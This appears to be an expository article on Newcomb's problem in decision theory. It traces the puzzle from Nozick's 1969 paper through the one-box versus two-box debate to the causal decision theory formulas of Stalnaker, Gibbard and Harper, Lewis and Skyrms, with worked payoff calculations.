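# Newcomb's problem and the case for taking one box, from Nozick to functional decision theory

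## The two boxes and the ideas needed to discuss them

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcome. A player faces two boxes and may take both or only one particular box. Someone who is very good at forecasting people's choices has already predicted what the player will do, and has put a million dollars in that particular box or left it empty, depending on the prediction. Two ordinary rules of sensible choice, which seldom conflict, then lead to opposite answers. Philosophers have argued in print since 1969 about which rule to follow, and the debate has produced several competing theories of rational choice.

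### The game

The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would one-box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would two-box.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
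|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Small changes to the details can make the problem easy, so they need to be stated carefully. Martin Gardner printed a statement of the rules by the philosopher Robert Nozick in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his *Scientific American* column for March 1974. The predictor has correctly forecast your choices in many other situations and many other people's choices in this one, so you have enormous confidence in it. Nozick suggested picturing it as a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures the state of your brain before making the forecast. The predictor makes its forecast, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and then you choose. You know these rules, the predictor knows that you know them, and so on, but you don't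 know which forecast it made. Tossing a coin doesn't get around the predictor, because if it foresees that you will leave the choice to chance, it leaves the opaque box empty.

You also play only once. In Arbital's online explainer *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor never plays twice with the same person, so there is no later round in which a reputation for one-boxing could help you. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a French chapter on Gardner's columns, states three more conditions: the choice is irrevocable, the predictor cannot alter the contents after sealing the boxes, and no influence runs backwards in time. The predictor is extremely accurate but not infallible.

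Some details of this setup are not essential to the problem. In Nozick's original version both boxes were opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) mention in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, and seeing the $1,000 makes no difference to the reasoning. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that even the order of events is not essential. The problem requires that nothing you do now affects whether the million is there, and putting the forecast first is a good way to guarantee this. The predictor could also make its forecast at the same moment as your choice, or even afterwards, provided your choice had no influence on it.

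### From Newcomb to Nozick

William Newcomb was a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, he came up with the puzzle in 1960 while thinking about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. He never published it. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that he preferred to discuss it with philosophers and physicists. Benford, who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

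One of the people Newcomb talked to was Martin Kruskal, a mathematician and physicist at Princeton, who passed the puzzle on in 1963 to Nozick, then completing a doctorate there. According to the online magazine Slate, the conversation took place at a cocktail party, which Nozick later described as the most consequential he had ever attended. He wrote about the problem in his dissertation, kept thinking about it on and off for some years, and in 1969 published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in a volume of essays honouring the philosopher Carl Hempel. Gardner introduced the problem to general readers in a July 1973 column.

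### Probabilities, causes and what would have happened

The two principles in Nozick's title are expected utility and dominance. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, in which a student decides whether to study for an exam, can introduce both if we add some invented numbers.

Utility is a measure of how much someone wants an outcome. Suppose passing is worth 100 points to the student, failing is worth nothing, and the effort of studying subtracts 10 points. Of 100 students like her, 60 studied and 54 of those passed; 40 did not study and 16 of those passed. In total 70 passed, so the unconditional probability of passing, written P(pass), is 0.7. The conditional probability of passing given that one studies, written P(pass | study), is the probability of studying and passing divided by the probability of studying, which is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. For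 those who do not study, it is 0.4.

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With the conditional probabilities, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 points and that of not studying is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so she should study.

Now suppose she reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that studying wastes 10 points of effort in both cases. One option dominates another when it is better however the world turns out to be, so by this reasoning not studying dominates studying. But she has ignored the fact that studying makes her more likely to pass. She makes the same mistake if she uses the unconditional probability of 0.7 in both sums, which gives 60 points for studying and 70 for not studying. Dominance is a reliable guide only when the act makes no difference to which state of the world obtains, and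 the difficulty in Newcomb's problem is deciding what "makes no difference" should mean.

Conditional probabilities can also mislead anyone who reads them as a measure of influence. The encyclopedia entry gives an example with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, with an even chance of each. Before any toss, the probability that the second toss will be heads is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the coin is probably biased toward heads, and the probability of heads on the second toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first toss is good evidence about the second but has no effect on it.

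A causal graph shows the difference using a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here one arrow runs from the coin's bias to the first toss and another from the bias to the second toss, with none between the tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that models of this kind yield predictions about interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, which cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. Suppose that after the first toss you turn the coin heads up without looking at how it fell. The bias no longer affects which face is showing, so heads is not evidence about the bias, as it would be if the coin had landed that way, and the probability of heads on the second toss stays at 0.5.

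The same models assign truth values or probabilities to counterfactual conditionals, which are claims about what would be the case if something were otherwise. These differ from plain "if" sentences about what actually happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a well-known pair of sentences, "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've." Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should accept the first, but the second is true only if something like a second assassin was standing by.

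Newcomb's problem has a graph much like the coin's. One arrow runs from your state of mind some time before the game to your choice, and another runs from it to the forecast, which determines the contents of the opaque box. No arrow runs from the choice to the contents. Your choice is excellent evidence about what is in the box because both depend on your earlier state of mind, just as the first toss is evidence about the second. If some outside force set your choice, cutting the arrow from your earlier state of mind, your choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, and the chance of a full box would not change. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether a person who is deliberating should think of her own choice as if an outside force had set it.

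### The two arguments in numbers

From here on dollars stand in for utility, so that a million is worth exactly a thousand times as much as a thousand.

The expected-utility argument starts from the predictor's accuracy, which is 99% in Slate's version of the calculation. Someone who one-boxes has a 0.99 chance of getting $1,000,000 and a 0.01 chance of getting nothing, which averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Someone who two-boxes has a 0.99 chance of getting $1,000 and a 0.01 chance of getting $1,001,000, which averages $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. On these figures, the average payoff from one-boxing is ninety times as large.

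The predictor need not be anywhere near that accurate. Write p for the probability that it forecast correctly, and assume that p is the same whichever option you take. Then:

- one-boxing averages 1,000,000p
- two-boxing averages 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or p is above 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. Many of Gardner's readers worked out this figure, and Nozick noted that they then saw no remaining problem. He added that the cutoff changes if a person's utility does not rise in proportion to the money.

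Lewis gave the general form of the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the value of the thousand to the value of the million. If value is proportional to dollars, r is 0.001. If the clear box held $900,000 instead, r would be 0.9 and the predictor would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

Lewis's threshold applies to the average of two conditional probabilities: the chance that the forecast is right given that you one-box, and the chance that it is right given that you two-box. A predictor's overall success rate is not a substitute. Slate observed that where most players one-box, a predictor could be right over 70% of the time by forecasting one-boxing for everybody. That is far above 50.05%, but such a predictor would fill the box for everybody, so two-boxers would collect $1,001,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000, and even the expected-utility argument would favour taking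 both. Lewis's average gives the same result, because the predictor is always right about one-boxers and never about two-boxers, so the average is 50%, just below the threshold. Schmidtz and Wright report a related caution from the philosopher Isaac Levi that if 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so, it does not follow that 90% of one-boxers find a full box.

The dominance argument ignores accuracy altogether. The predictor has finished its work, and the million is in the box or it isn't. Let q be the chance that it is there, whatever you take that chance to be, and hold q fixed while you compare the options:

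- one-boxing averages 1,000,000q
- two-boxing averages 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes averages $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the value of q, so we don't need to know q or derive a threshold. The averages are $501,000 and $500,000 when q is 0.5, and $991,000 and $990,000 when q is 0.99.

Redrawing the payoff table can remove the dominance argument, but it does not resolve the conflict. Schmidtz and Wright set out an alternative table, which Nozick had also used, with columns for "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither option is better in both columns, though the game is the same. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the standard advice that the states in such a table must be independent of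 the acts. A defender of either table can claim to have followed this advice, because it does not specify whether the independence should be probabilistic or causal. The predictor's chance of being right is 99% whichever option you take, so "right" and "wrong" are probabilistically independent of your act, while the forecast itself is causally independent of it.

Wolpert and Benford think the conflict comes from confusing two different games. In one, the predictor's accuracy is given and the player sets only the chance of taking one box or two. In the other, the chance of each forecast is given and the player chooses freely whatever the forecast was. They prove that the two descriptions cannot both hold in general. For instance, if a player one-boxes three times in four regardless of the forecast, the predictor cannot be right every time. They regard this as a resolution of the paradox. It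 does show that the two sets of assumptions cannot be combined, but a player facing the boxes still has to decide which set describes the situation, which amounts to the original question of whether to take one box or two.

Both arguments use the same four payoffs and average them in the same way, differing only in the probability they assign to the opaque box being full. The expected-utility argument uses the conditional probability P(full | act), which later became the basis of evidential decision theory. This probability is 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, so one-boxing has an expected payoff $979,000 higher. The dominance argument, which causal decision theorists later took up, uses a single P(full) for both acts, which makes the expected payoff of two-boxing $1,000 higher.

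## 1969 to 1977: why taking one box looked like belief in magic

In his 1969 paper, Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over which answer was right. Many on each side, he wrote, thought the other was "just being silly" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Two-boxers thought it silly to give up $1,000 for money that was already either in the box or not.

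*Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt, 1998) retells a story by the philosopher Michael Dummett about someone who behaves similarly. The young men of a tribe spend two days travelling to a lion hunt, two days hunting and two days coming home. The chief dances to make them brave, and he dances for all six days, even though the hunt is over after the fourth. He has not yet heard how it went, and in his experience the men turn out to have been brave when he dances and not otherwise. Schmidt calls this "magical" backward causation. To a two-boxer, someone who leaves the $1,000 behind is likewise trying to influence something that has already happened.

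The accusation of magical thinking combines several complaints. One is that one-boxers believe their choice can affect the past and change the prediction. Another, which Nozick himself made, is that they accept that the contents are settled but still try to improve them by producing a sign of a full box. Psychologists later called a similar habit "quasi-magical" thinking. Other critics objected to the story itself, because a predictor that good would have to be something like a god, and nobody facing it would have a free choice.

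### The son and the scholar's gene

Nozick first made both options as tempting as he could, using additions that Craig (1987) describes in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*. Suppose that everyone who has taken only the opaque box got the million, and that all the "shrewdies" who followed the dominance argument got $1,000. A bystander could sensibly offer high odds that you will get only $1,000 if you take both boxes, and so could you, if the payout came later. But suppose also that the opaque box has a transparent side, through which someone who wishes you well can see whether the million is there. Whatever he sees, he hopes that you will take both boxes, and you know this.

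The philosopher George Schlesinger developed the well-wisher into a full argument in 1974. He argued that a well-informed friend who always recommends what is in your best interest would recommend taking both boxes. If one-boxing were in your best interest, then doing what is in your best interest would not be in your best interest. Craig replied that a friend who understood the predictor would have nothing to hope for. The friend would be glad that you were about to one-box if he saw the million, and sorry that you were about to take both if he saw an empty box. This is a fair account of what the friend would expect, but he could expect you to one-box and still think that you would be $1,000 richer if you took both, unless he also thought that in that case the million would never have been there.

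None of this settles when dominance reasoning is legitimate. It gave the wrong answer for the student deciding whether to study. An obvious remedy is to use it only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities. Nozick had suggested this rule in his 1963 dissertation, with reservations because of Newcomb's problem, and Richard Jeffrey suggested it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Under this rule the player should take one box, since the contents are not probabilistically independent of the choice. In 1969 Nozick rejected the rule because of the following case.

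A man knows that his father was either S or T, but not which. S had a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their middle thirties, and any child of his will have inherited it. T did not have the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, whoever inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward the behaviour typical of scholars. The son must decide whether to go to graduate school or play professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. Craig puts numbers on the outcomes:

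| | S is the father | T is the father |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

Graduate school is 5 points better in each column, so it dominates. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of the men in his position who become academics have the gene, and 10% of those who become ball players. With these conditional probabilities, the expected value is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8 for graduate school and 0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × 95 = 83 for baseball. By this reckoning, he should give up the career he prefers because ball players in his position are less likely to die young.

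Nozick called the reasoning "perfectly wild". Choosing baseball might be good news about who the son's father was, but it cannot change that. It leaves the son 5 points worse off without protecting him. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate whenever the acts do not influence the states, even if the acts are evidence about the states.

He also did not think it crucial that the states be fixed before the player chooses. The dominance argument would be just as strong if the predictor waited for the player's choice and only then filled the box or left it empty, according to its earlier forecast.

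Later medical versions of Newcomb's problem follow the same pattern, with a hidden condition that causes both a harmless act and a disease. Schmidtz and Wright discuss the best known, which comes from a hypothesis of the statistician R. A. Fisher. In this version, a defective gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking does not cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking and knows all this would gain nothing by giving it up. They also mention a religious parallel, in which God has already decided whom to save and a neurotic urge to be devout is a side effect of his grace. Devout people are then more likely to go to heaven, but their devotion is not what gets them there.

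Schmidtz and Wright emphasise how much these examples depend on stipulation. We know that the smoker would gain nothing by stopping, but only because we are told that smoking is harmless in the story. Someone who lacks that guarantee and suspects that smoking might cause cancer has a good reason not to smoke.

### A flaw that Nozick admitted

In a footnote to the 1969 paper, Nozick conceded that his example was not fully satisfactory. The son already knows that he would prefer to be an academic, and this preference should be as strong a sign of the gene as the choice itself. If he then picks baseball because of a calculation about genes, his choice does not make the gene less likely. The probability that S is his father is therefore the same for both careers. Expected utility then favours graduate school by 5 points, just as dominance does, so the example does not produce the conflict between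 the two principles that it was designed to show.

To repair it, Nozick needed an inherited tendency to *decide* in a certain way. People would have to be unable to detect this tendency from their preferences, and anyone who decided the other way would have to be likely to lack it, even if a calculation about genes had led them to that decision. He wrote that it was unclear how to work out such details coherently. Defenders of evidential decision theory later developed the same thought into a general reply, the "tickle defence". This defence applies less obviously to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor foresees the choice however the player reaches it, including by calculation.

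Nozick set aside the possibility of influence backwards in time, though he allowed that in some situations it might be the only basis for refusing to use dominance. He also admitted to an intuition, which his argument did not remove, that such influence somehow exists. Even someone who grants that it does not, he added, may be unable to escape this feeling.

Nozick traced this feeling to the way we explain the contents of the box. The million is there because the predictor believed you would take only the opaque box, so the explanation refers to your act even though the act did not cause the money to be there. In contrast, we can explain why the son has the gene without mentioning his career. In another of Nozick's parallel cases, which involved a vaccine, he briefly felt that he had "succeeded too well" and that perhaps one should reject the dominant option.

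It is hard to say whether this difference should affect the decision or only explains why people find it difficult. In his guest column for Gardner in March 1974, Nozick warned against forcing an answer by analogy, because whatever makes one case clear and another difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently. He concluded that anyone who offers an analogy must explain why the difficult case is less clear without citing anything that would justify a different choice. He thought his 1969 paper had at least attempted this, and he held one-boxers to the same standard. One reader, Robert Heppe, had written that the game is equivalent to one in which the player moves first and openly. Another, A. S. Gilbert, compared it to a game in which an observer watches the player choose and tries to transmit the choice to a mind reader in the next room. In both games the choice comes first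 and can influence the guess, but two-boxers deny that it can in Newcomb's problem.

The complaint about producing signs does apply to one-boxing as people usually defended it in these years. The calculation that gave one-boxing an average of $990,000 uses conditional probabilities just as the son did. A one-boxer who relies on it must accept that he should play baseball, argue that his choice would not really be evidence about the gene, or find a difference between a gene and a prediction that matters to the decision. The complaint shows that the predictor's record is not enough to justify taking one box, but it does not prove that taking one box is wrong, since there could be a better argument for it.

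### One box without backward causation

The charge that one-boxers believe in backward causation is much weaker. Their main argument has no premise about causes, and two-boxers accept the conditional probabilities it uses. Nozick explained that people who accept the dominance argument fully expect to get $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. Many of Gardner's readers had wrongly supposed that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor.

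Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit made an early case for taking one box in "Newcomb's Paradox Revisited" (1972). Craig lists them among the philosophers who held that dominance reasoning is valid only if the states are both causally and probabilistically independent of the acts. On this view, the player should go by expected utility because the contents of the opaque box are not probabilistically independent of the choice. Bar-Hillel and Margalit urged their readers to take one box and "join the millionaire's club". Their argument does not require the choice to influence the past. But Nozick had rejected the same independence requirement three years earlier, and relying on it leaves one-boxers with the problem of the son.

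Some one-boxers did appeal to backward causation. Several of Gardner's readers maintained that if anyone could set up the game, we might have to revise our view that causes cannot follow their effects. Newcomb thought he could challenge them with a variant in which the opaque box holds a slip of paper. The predictor has written an expression for a whole number on the slip, and you get the million only if the number is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if it foresees that you will one-box. Newcomb's objection was that your choice surely cannot determine whether a number is prime. Nozick, though a two-boxer, thought that believers in backward causation had an easy answer. They could say that your choice affects which expression the predictor wrote, but not whether the number it stands for is prime.

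Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, used an analogy with quantum mechanics to dispute the claim that the box's contents are already fixed. In the two-slit experiment, it is false to say that the electron went through one slit or the other. He suggested that it may be equally false to say that the box is either full or empty before anyone opens it, and that there is only some amplitude for each (the quantity from which quantum theory derives probabilities). Nozick asked him to imagine that the far side of the box is transparent and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. On Kalelkar's account, this should change the problem significantly because the observer would already have settled the contents, but it does not seem to change anything for the player.

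If the choice caused the prediction, both sides would agree on taking one box. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, accepted that one-boxing would then be justified, because the choice would affect the contents through the earlier prediction. Leslie (1991) likewise held that the paradox would disappear if the player knew that the causation worked this way. Nozick, too, would have taken one box if the predictor looked into the future and saw what he did. So a player who takes one box because they believe in backward causation is following the two-boxers' own principle, and any mistake they make is about physics.

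Even a little doubt about the physics may be reason enough to take one box. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that the choice had no causal bearing on the contents, but they think a player who cannot rule out such a connection has a reason to take only the opaque box. If the choice completely controlled the prediction, one-boxing would gain $999,000, and if it had no influence, one-boxing would lose $1,000. One-boxing is therefore the better bet whenever the chance of complete control is above one in a thousand. The standard problem rules this reason out by stipulating that the choice has no influence, but real readers may not manage to believe the stipulation.

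Craig defended one-boxing with a predictor that knows the future directly, and denied that this involves backward causation. If you take one box tomorrow, the statement that you will do so is already true today, and an all-knowing God believes every true statement. Your act makes the statement true without causing anything in the past. If you were going to act differently, a different statement would have been true, and God would have believed that instead. This argument may work for God, but Craig acknowledged that Nozick's original predictor does not know the future this way. A predictor that works from brain measurements can only infer what you will do from your earlier state, so Craig's argument does not apply to it.

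### Free will and the godlike predictor

Some of Gardner's readers thought the game was impossible, for reasons unrelated to which option is better. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, argued that the predictor would have to know about every light signal that would reach the player's eyes, and could learn this in time only through something faster than light. This may be a good objection to perfect prediction, but it does not affect a merely good predictor, which is all that the expected-utility argument needs.

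Other readers found a contradiction in the story. If someone can predict decisions with near certainty, they said, people have no free will and so make no real choices, yet the player has to choose. Nozick thought this objection was hard to defend, because the predictor appears to foresee precisely the player's choices. He added that predictability does not imply determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens, since an uncaused decision might cause an earlier prediction. Determinism does not imply predictability either, because the laws of nature might fix events in a way that nobody could compute, even in principle. And freedom must involve more than the absence of a cause, since a person would not be responsible for an act that merely happened without one.

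The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who described himself as a determinist, wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation. He argued that any human being worthy of the name would prefer to have free will if such a thing could exist, and that taking both boxes would at least express that preference, "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty". He thought he would probably lose a million dollars, but if God had made a mistake, he would get the money and show that God is not all-knowing. This argument for two-boxing does not rely on dominance. Nozick noticed that nobody had written in with the corresponding argument for one box, which is that you will either get the million or prove that the predictor can make mistakes.

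Bar-Hillel and Margalit responded to the same worry in the opposite way. They thought that such a predictor, if it existed, would be evidence that free choice is an illusion. But the illusion would remain, and "one has to behave as if free choice exists", which for them meant taking one box. In 1975, the philosopher James Cargile thought that the player remains free and merely "cannot escape being 'seen'" making the choice. Craig similarly argued that if God foreknows you will one-box, it follows that you won't take both boxes, but it doesn't follow that you are unable to.

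None of this is an objection to one-boxing in particular. If being predictable means the player has no real choice, advice to take both boxes is as pointless as advice to take one.

### Mackie's question: how does the predictor do it?

Mackie suspected that the story was incoherent. He called the predictor "the seer" and cut the prize to $10,000, reasoning that a million dollars might be a curse. (By Lewis's formula, the smaller prize raises the accuracy needed for the expected-utility argument to 55%.) He then asked how the seer could have acquired such a record of correct predictions. What the player should do depends largely on the answer.

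| How the seer succeeds | What the player should do |
|---|---|
| The seer always puts the money in, and a hidden trapdoor removes it if the player goes for both boxes | Take one box |
| The choice acts backwards in time on the prediction | Take one box |
| The seer plays repeatedly with the same person and learns from earlier rounds | Take one box |
| The seer hypnotises players into choosing as predicted | Two boxes would pay more, but the player is not free to take them |
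| The seer has an infallible science of psychology | Advice comes too late, because the player's character has already fixed the choice |
| The seer has been lucky, or uses a psychology or hypnosis that a player can occasionally defeat | Take both boxes |

A player who can shape his own character before the seer examines it can also become the kind of person who takes one box. Mackie thought it would be even better, if possible, to appear to be such a person and then change one's mind at the last minute. Some of Gardner's readers had the same idea. If the prediction came before they had begun thinking about the problem, they would take both boxes. If it came later, they would do their best to settle on one box, and some hoped to switch at the end. They were right that the timing matters, since deliberation can influence a prediction that nobody has yet made, but Nozick thought those who hoped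 to switch "gave the predictor too little credit".

The intended story has a predictor whose success is no accident, boxes whose contents the choice cannot affect, and a player who can still be moved by reasons when choosing. Mackie held that no situation fits this whole description, and that the game "simply cannot occur". If he is right, people who disagree about whether to take one box or two are filling in the story differently, and neither side is superstitious.

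His argument assumes that reasons can no longer affect a choice that follows from the player's character. Nozick had already suggested another view in 1974, when he discussed whether a determinist can have good grounds for believing in determinism. The causes of a belief might "go through" reasons, so that they produce the belief only because the reasons are good. He thought that causes of this kind might not trouble us in the case of actions either, although he did not see how to extend the idea to wrong acts. If a player's choice is caused in this way, someone who knows how the player reasons can foresee it, and the reasons still affect it.

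To refute the claim that the game cannot occur, Schmidt described a physically plausible way to play it. His predictors are "dwarfs", many orders of magnitude smaller than the particles that make up human bodies. They can measure those particles so accurately that they predict human behaviour up to 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers predict the motion of planets. They write either £0 or £1,000,000 on a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, put it in one box, and leave an ordinary cheque for £1,000 in the other. The player then has one minute to take the £1,000 or leave it. Nothing travels into the past, and everything obeys deterministic laws.

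Schmidt thinks a player in this position would naturally say that the choice influences what the dwarfs wrote, although he grants that in other senses of "causation" it does not. The story is set in an imaginary universe that obeys classical physics, so it does not show that anyone could build such a predictor in ours. But it combines the features that Mackie thought incompatible, provided that a choice can be open to reasons and still follow from the state of the player's brain.

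## 1972 to 1999: causal decision theory and the expert case for two boxes

Nozick allowed dominance reasoning when your acts do not influence the states of the world. That condition is enough to apply dominance to Newcomb's problem, but it gives little guidance when an act influences some of what matters and is only evidence about the rest. From 1972, several philosophers looked for a single formula to cover every case, and they found one by changing the probabilities used to calculate expected utility. Their theory, causal decision theory (CDT), recommends taking both boxes, while the theory they rejected, evidential decision theory (EDT), recommends taking one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the prevailing theory among people who distinguish between the two.

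### Jeffrey's formula

Richard Jeffrey had stated the evidential theory in 1965, before Newcomb's problem was in print. On his theory the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A & S)

This is expected utility with conditional probabilities, and the Σ means that you add up one term for each possible state S. For the boxes it comes to:

- V(one box) = 1,000,000 × P(full | one box)
- V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × P(full | both boxes) + 1,000

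Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) turned this into a test. Taking one box has the higher value when P(full | one box) exceeds P(full | both boxes) by more than 0.001. A predictor who is right 99% of the time easily meets the test, and the values are then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

The formula is attractive because it contains no causal terms, which Jeffrey left out to keep the theory simple, and because it gives the same answer however you divide up the states. If the columns of the payoff table are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing is still worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is still worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

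V measures how good the news would be if you learned that you had done A. Causal theorists object that someone who maximises V is "managing the news", a phrase Gallow reports in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. Such a person may prefer an act that is a sign of a good world to one that would make the world better. The son who gives up graduate school because ball players tend to lack the gene is doing this.

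### Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper: what would happen if

In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested a remedy in a letter to Lewis. Keep the rest of the formula, he proposed, but replace the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional sentence, "if I did A, then S would obtain". With A > S standing for that sentence, the expected utility of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

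On Stalnaker's earlier account, such a sentence is true if S holds in the possible world that is most like the actual one except that you do A. In Newcomb's problem, that world has the same prediction and the same box contents as the actual one, whether A is taking one box or taking both. So P(one box > full) and P(both boxes > full) both equal P(full). If q is that probability, the formula gives the same sums as the dominance argument, 1,000,000q for one box and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for both.

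The table with "right" and "wrong" columns no longer supports taking one box. If you took one box, the predictor would be right exactly when the box is full, which has probability q. If you took both, the predictor would be right exactly when the box is empty, which has probability 1 − q. The expected utility of taking both is therefore 1,000 × (1 − q) + 1,001,000 × q, which is still 1,000,000q + 1,000. Expected utility and dominance now both favor taking both boxes, whichever table the player draws.

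Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976), which appeared in a book in 1978. Gibbard and Harper began from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. Their formula uses outcomes O in place of states:

U(A) = Σ P(A > O) × V(O)

Gibbard and Harper kept Jeffrey's V as a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be, and introduced U, which measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals. They argued that U is the genuine expected utility. One of their examples has the structure of Nozick's gene case. King David wants another man's wife and fears a revolt. He has read that kings without charisma tend both to act unjustly and to suffer revolts, though unjust acts do not cause the revolts. Sending for her would be bad news about his charisma,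 so he maximizes V by leaving her alone, but as far as the revolt is concerned, he maximizes U by sending for her.

All of this depends on a particular reading of the conditional. A one-boxer could say, "If I took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there." That is a backtracking counterfactual, because it reasons from the act back to what must have come before it. Someone who put backtracking counterfactuals into Stalnaker's formula would get about 0.99 for P(one box > full) and would take one box. Lewis said that only the ordinary, non-backtracking kind persuaded him, and the encyclopedia gives a reason to agree. Someone standing at the edge of a cliff should not reason that if she were to jump, she would be wearing a parachute. The example is convincing about cliffs, but it includes nothing like the predictor's record of being right 99 times out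 of 100.

### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper's formula works only if there is always a definite fact about which outcome an act would have. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of paying $100 for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps it is neither true that the coin would land heads if you bought the ticket nor true that it would land tails. If you are sure of that, both conditionals have probability zero, so every term in the formula's sum is zero and the formula rates buying the ticket as no worse than declining it.

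Lewis's "Causal Decision Theory" (1981) avoided this by moving the causal information into the states. A dependency hypothesis, written K, is a complete account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You are unsure which dependency hypothesis is true, so you average over them:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

In this formula, P(K) is your unconditional probability for K, so it is the same whichever act you are evaluating. A dependency hypothesis can also specify chances. For the coin, the hypothesis would be that if you bought the ticket, you would have an even chance of losing $99 or $100, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

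The example of the student deciding whether to study shows that this theory does not repeat the mistake of using dominance too freely. Suppose that studying causes the difference in pass rates, and that she gives probability 0.4 to passing whatever she does, 0.5 to passing only if she studies and 0.1 to failing whatever she does. Passing is worth 100 points and studying subtracts 10, so U(study) = 0.4 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, while U(not study) = 0.4 × 100 = 40. Conditional probabilities gave the same figures, because here studying is evidence of passing only to the extent that it causes passing.

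For the boxes there are two dependency hypotheses. In one, the million is there whatever you take, and in the other it is missing whatever you take. Then:

- U(one box) = P(K-full) × 1,000,000 + P(K-empty) × 0
- U(both boxes) = P(K-full) × 1,001,000 + P(K-empty) × 1,000

The two probabilities add up to 1, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever their values, as in the dominance argument. This holds even for a player who is certain that she will take one box and therefore thinks it 99% likely that the million is there.

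The result could be reversed only by a different kind of hypothesis, in which the box would be full if you took it alone and empty if you took both. Schmidtz and Wright have this possibility in mind when they advise taking one box if there is more than one chance in a thousand that your choice controls the prediction. Their arithmetic is correct under CDT, but the standard problem gives such hypotheses a probability of zero.

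Lewis had to insist on dependency hypotheses because his formula can fail with other states. If the states are "right" and "wrong", each with an unconditional probability, one-boxing comes out at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, as in EDT. But whether the predictor is right depends on what you do. If the box is full, taking it alone makes the prediction right, and taking both makes it wrong. The formula does even worse if each state specifies how much money you end up with, because then every act gets the same score.

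### What Skyrms and Joyce added

Brian Skyrms published a similar theory in 1980. He disliked relying on conditionals whose meaning nobody had settled, so his K lists the factors outside your influence that bear on the outcome of your act. He then uses ordinary conditional probabilities for the factors C that you can influence:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K & A) × U(C & K & A)

In Newcomb's problem, K covers the contents of the boxes and nothing relevant remains for C, so Skyrms's theory gives the same answer as Lewis's. Gallow shows that the two formulas agree under fairly mild assumptions. Skyrms was willing to restate his theory with counterfactuals once he had defined them in terms of chance.

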